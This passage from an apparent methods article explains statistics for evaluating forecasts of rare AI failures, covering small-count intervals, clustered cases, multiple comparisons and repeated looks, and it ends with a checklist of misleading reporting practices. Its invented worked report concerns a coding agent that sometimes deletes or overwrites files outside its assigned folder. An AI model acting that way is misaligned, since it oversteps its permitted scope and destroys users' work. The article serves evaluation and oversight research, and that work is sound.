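| Wilson | 0.5% to 3.1% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.3% to 3.1% |

When an evaluation's expected number of failures is 3.5, a 95% bootstrap interval contains that number only 85% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss are entirely below it. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) reports that Wald and parametric bootstrap intervals for rare events fell short of their stated 90% coverage by up to 30 percentage points when people had reviewed only a small share of the events. The only consistently reliable method in that study also gave the widest intervals.

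With three failures, about 5% of resamples contain none, and the BSS of those resamples is undefined if the evaluator recomputes the base rate in each one. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same problem for ratios of event probabilities, and finds no clear justification for the common practice of discarding the affected resamples.

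Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several remedies by simulation. The Wald interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate. The Wilson and exact intervals did better, as did a bootstrap that first adds one or two invented successes and the same number of invented failures to the data. That bootstrap suits a simple proportion, such as the share of failures that a forecaster flagged, but it suits a skill score less well because each invented case would need an invented forecast. With fewer than about ten failures, it is better to report the counts, an exact interval for the rate and the lead in nats, and to omit an interval for the BSS.

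### Failures that share a cause

All of these calculations assume independent cases. Suppose the baseline forecast is 8 failures, a forecaster predicts 16, and 16 occur. If the failures are independent, the forecaster leads by 3.1 nats, or 22 to 1. If they always come in bursts of four, each caused by one faulty update, then 4 bursts occurred where the baseline forecast was 2, and the lead is only 0.8 nats, or 2.2 to 1.

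Clustering also widens the interval. Sixteen independent failures give a 95% interval of 9 to 26 for the expected number, which excludes the baseline's 8. If the failures instead came in four bursts of four, the interval is 4 to 41, which includes 8.

When the dependence is weaker, statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the design effect to prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 290.

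In AlignmentForecastBench, Chen and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.027 on their best forecaster's AUROC of 0.801, calculated by resampling the 426 test cases one at a time. But the cases come from 27 fine-tuned models, each tested for 15 or 16 failure modes, and a dataset that brings out one failure mode usually brings out several. If the correlation within a fine-tuned model were 0.2, the 426 cases would carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the standard error would roughly double. Even the 27 models are not fully independent, because they share five original models and nine datasets.

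Chen and colleagues allow for dependence elsewhere in the paper. When they grouped the training cases by dataset, the p-value for one of their forecaster's four inputs, the target model's behaviour before fine-tuning, rose from 0.003 to 0.086. They also redrew the split between training and test cases 200 times, holding out different models and datasets, and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. They attribute this spread to differences between combinations of model and dataset rather than to noise in the forecaster, but a developer with a new model and a new dataset still faces it.

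In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, Żatuchin (2026) predicted which brands Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would name when buyers asked for recommendations, and fixed the forecasts before collecting the answers. Each round had 648 outcomes, but they came from nine basic questions, each asked in three languages, for two markets, and repeated three times. Żatuchin resampled whole questions, each with all its translations and repeats, and compared the forecasters on the same draws. In the first round, forecasts based on each question's own history had a Brier score of 0.060, against 0.113 for a baseline that used each brand's overall rate. The interval for the difference was 0.025 to 0.086.

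There are only nine families, and Żatuchin calls the intervals approximate. In another round, the forecasts beat three baselines in all nine families, giving a sign-flip p-value of 0.0039 (2/512), the smallest two-sided value possible with nine groups.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a related study of which people language models name, measured the effect of ignoring such groups. With 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, the raw number of answers overstated the precision more than fivefold, and resampling single answers made some intervals about a third too narrow. The same grouping helps when comparing models that all answered the same prompts, because differences in difficulty cancel out, as in any paired comparison.

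Ignoring groups can also lead evaluators to declare a winner without enough evidence. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of closely ranked language models on a multiple-choice test. It found four pairs too close to call when treating the questions as independent, and five or six when grouping them by subject.

Resampling whole groups is still unreliable when there are very few of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a threshold of about 50 groups, below which the usual group-adjusted standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of groups that contain failures alongside the number of failures. If failures cluster in time, the groups can be weeks.

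### Many failure types and repeated looks

An evaluator who tests 20 failure types separately will probably find a "significant" result by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for every comparison the user ran, including the ones the user might prefer not to report. It offers two standard methods, both of which start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Here they are for five invented failure types:

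| Failure type | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it accepts A and B. It keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, which suits a claim that a developer will act on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts everything up to it, here A to D. It allows more false findings but keeps their expected share of all findings below 5%, which suits a screen that decides which failures to study further.

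A simple correction for testing several failure types is to add the natural logarithm of the number of types to the threshold in nats. For 20 types, the threshold rises from 3 nats to 6, and showing that one type's rate has doubled takes about 31 failures of that type. Registering a single total score avoids the correction, but the total can hide that a forecaster is very good at one type and useless at the rest.

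Testing the data repeatedly as it comes in causes the same problem. If an evaluator runs an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a forecaster with no advantage passes about 14% of the time. With ten tests, the figure is about 19%.

The likelihood ratio is safer when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly. If the baseline's probabilities are correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in the forecaster's favour is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. This holds only if the forecaster commits to each probability before its outcome and the evaluator doesn't pick the best of several forecasters afterwards. A high ratio may also mean only that the baseline was outdated. An evaluator who stops when the ratio is high will still overestimate the forecaster's lead.

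A pass mark can lead forecasters to state probabilities they don't believe. Mason describes a forecaster who will earn a bonus if the average Brier score over ten days is below 0.1. After nine days the average is 0.11, and the forecaster believes the tenth day's event has a 20% chance of happening. Stating 20% gives a final score of 0.103 if the event doesn't happen and 0.163 if it does, so the forecaster misses the bonus either way. Stating 0% gives 0.099 if the event doesn't happen, and so an 80% chance of the bonus. A developer that publishes forecasts only when they pass a threshold creates the same incentive to misreport.

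### A complete report on an invented forecast

The following report is about a coding agent that sometimes deletes files it should not touch. The evaluator registered these items before the first run:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | The agent deletes or overwrites a file outside its assigned folder, even if it later restores the file |
| Case | One agent run |
| Eligible population | 1,000 internal coding tasks, each attempted ten times; no exclusions |
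| Time window | 5 to 18 October 2026, with labels final on 1 November |
| Grader | A language model flags runs; people read every flagged run and 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs |
| Forecasts | 10%, 0.4% or 0.1%, recorded before each run |
| Baseline 1, pooled rate | 0.31%, from 24 failures in 8,000 runs in September |
| Baseline 2, group rates | 1.03% for runs with access to shared drives (16 failures in 1,600) and 0.13% for the rest (8 in 6,400) |
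| Score | Total log score; Brier score as a secondary measure |
| Test | 95% interval for the lead in log score, adjusted for repeated runs of a task; baseline 2 only if the forecast beats baseline 1; no early looks |

All three baseline rates are Jeffreys estimates. Testing the baselines in a fixed order and stopping at the first failed test removes the need for a multiple-comparison correction.

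The counts come next:

| Runs | Number | Forecast | Failures forecast | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drives, high risk | 200 | 10% | 20 | 14 |
| Shared drives, other | 1,800 | 0.4% | 7.2 | 8 |
| No shared drives | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 35.2 | 30 |

The scores follow from the counts:

| | Forecast | Baseline 1, pooled rate | Baseline 2, group rates |
|---|---|---|---|
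| Brier score | 0.002916 | 0.002991 | 0.002975 |
| Total log score | 166.4 | 204.2 | 184.7 |
| Forecast's lead in nats, with 95% interval | | 37.8 (1 to 74) | 18.3 (−6 to 43) |
| BSS, with 95% interval | | 0.025 (−0.04 to 0.09) | 0.020 (−0.04 to 0.08) |

If all runs were independent, the standard errors of the two leads would be 13.5 and 9.0 nats. But the score differences had a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task, this correlation gives a design effect of 1.9, which multiplies the standard errors and the widths of the intervals by 1.38.

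The September record is compatible with pooled base rates from 0.20% to 0.44%. The Brier skill score stays between 0.025 and 0.026 over that range.

*Break-even rate.* There is none. The best constant forecast for these outcomes, 0.3%, would have scored 0.002991, so the forecast beats every constant.

The language model grader flagged 52 runs, and people confirmed 30 of them as failures. People also read 3,000 of the unflagged runs and found no failures, so the grader probably missed fewer than 10 in the whole sample. If it missed 10, and all of them fell where they would lower the forecast's score most, the forecast's leads would drop to about 26 and 9 nats.

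*Conclusion.* The forecasts beat the pooled rate on the registered score, but only narrowly when the interval accounts for repeated runs. They probably contain information beyond the group rates, but this sample doesn't establish it. A test with an 80% chance of settling the question would need about 37,000 runs, or 110 failures. Of the runs given a 10% forecast, 7% failed, so those forecasts were too high. The report covers only internal coding tasks.

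The BSS of 0.025 is low, but a forecaster who knew the exact failure rate in each of the three groups would have scored only 0.031. *The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) shows that many scores for yes-or-no warnings also shrink towards zero as events become rarer, which can give the false impression that rare events can't be forecast. The counts give a better idea of the forecast's practical value: 2% of the runs contained 14 of the 30 failures.

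### Faults a reader can spot

Some of these faults appear in otherwise careful work. Chen and colleagues, for instance, report accuracy on a version of their test set rebalanced so that half the cases were failures. This is a legitimate way to measure how well a forecaster separates failures from successes, but building such a set requires knowing the outcomes, and the result doesn't show how well the forecaster performs at the real failure rate of 22%.

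| Fault | Why it misleads | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A raw Brier score alone | A score of 0.003 is what the base rate earns when 0.3% of cases fail | The baseline's score on the same cases |
| A baseline of 0.5 | Anyone who knows that failures are rare can beat it | A base rate, and group rates where groups differ |
| The number of cases without the number of failures | 780,000 responses may contain only eight failures | Failures forecast and observed, by group |
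| A subset chosen by outcome | It can select exactly the cases in which the baseline did badly | All the cases, or a subset chosen by forecast |
| A test set rebalanced to half failures | It replaces the real base rate with 50% | Scores at the natural rate |
| AUROC alone | It ignores calibration, and pooled groups inflate it | A Brier or log score, and AUROC within groups |
| A base rate with no source or date | It may come from the scored cases or from an older system | The counts and dates behind it, and the break-even rate |
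| Error bars from single cases that share a model, task or prompt | They are too narrow | The number of groups, and intervals that resample whole groups |
| A bootstrap interval from a handful of failures | It can leave out the true value far more often than stated | Exact intervals and the lead in nats |
| One significant result among many failure types | Luck alone often produces one | Every comparison, with an adjustment |
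| Labels from a grader that nobody audited | False alarms can outnumber real failures | The number of flagged and unflagged cases that people read |
| No dated record of the forecasts | The forecaster may have known the outcomes | The registration and all later changes |
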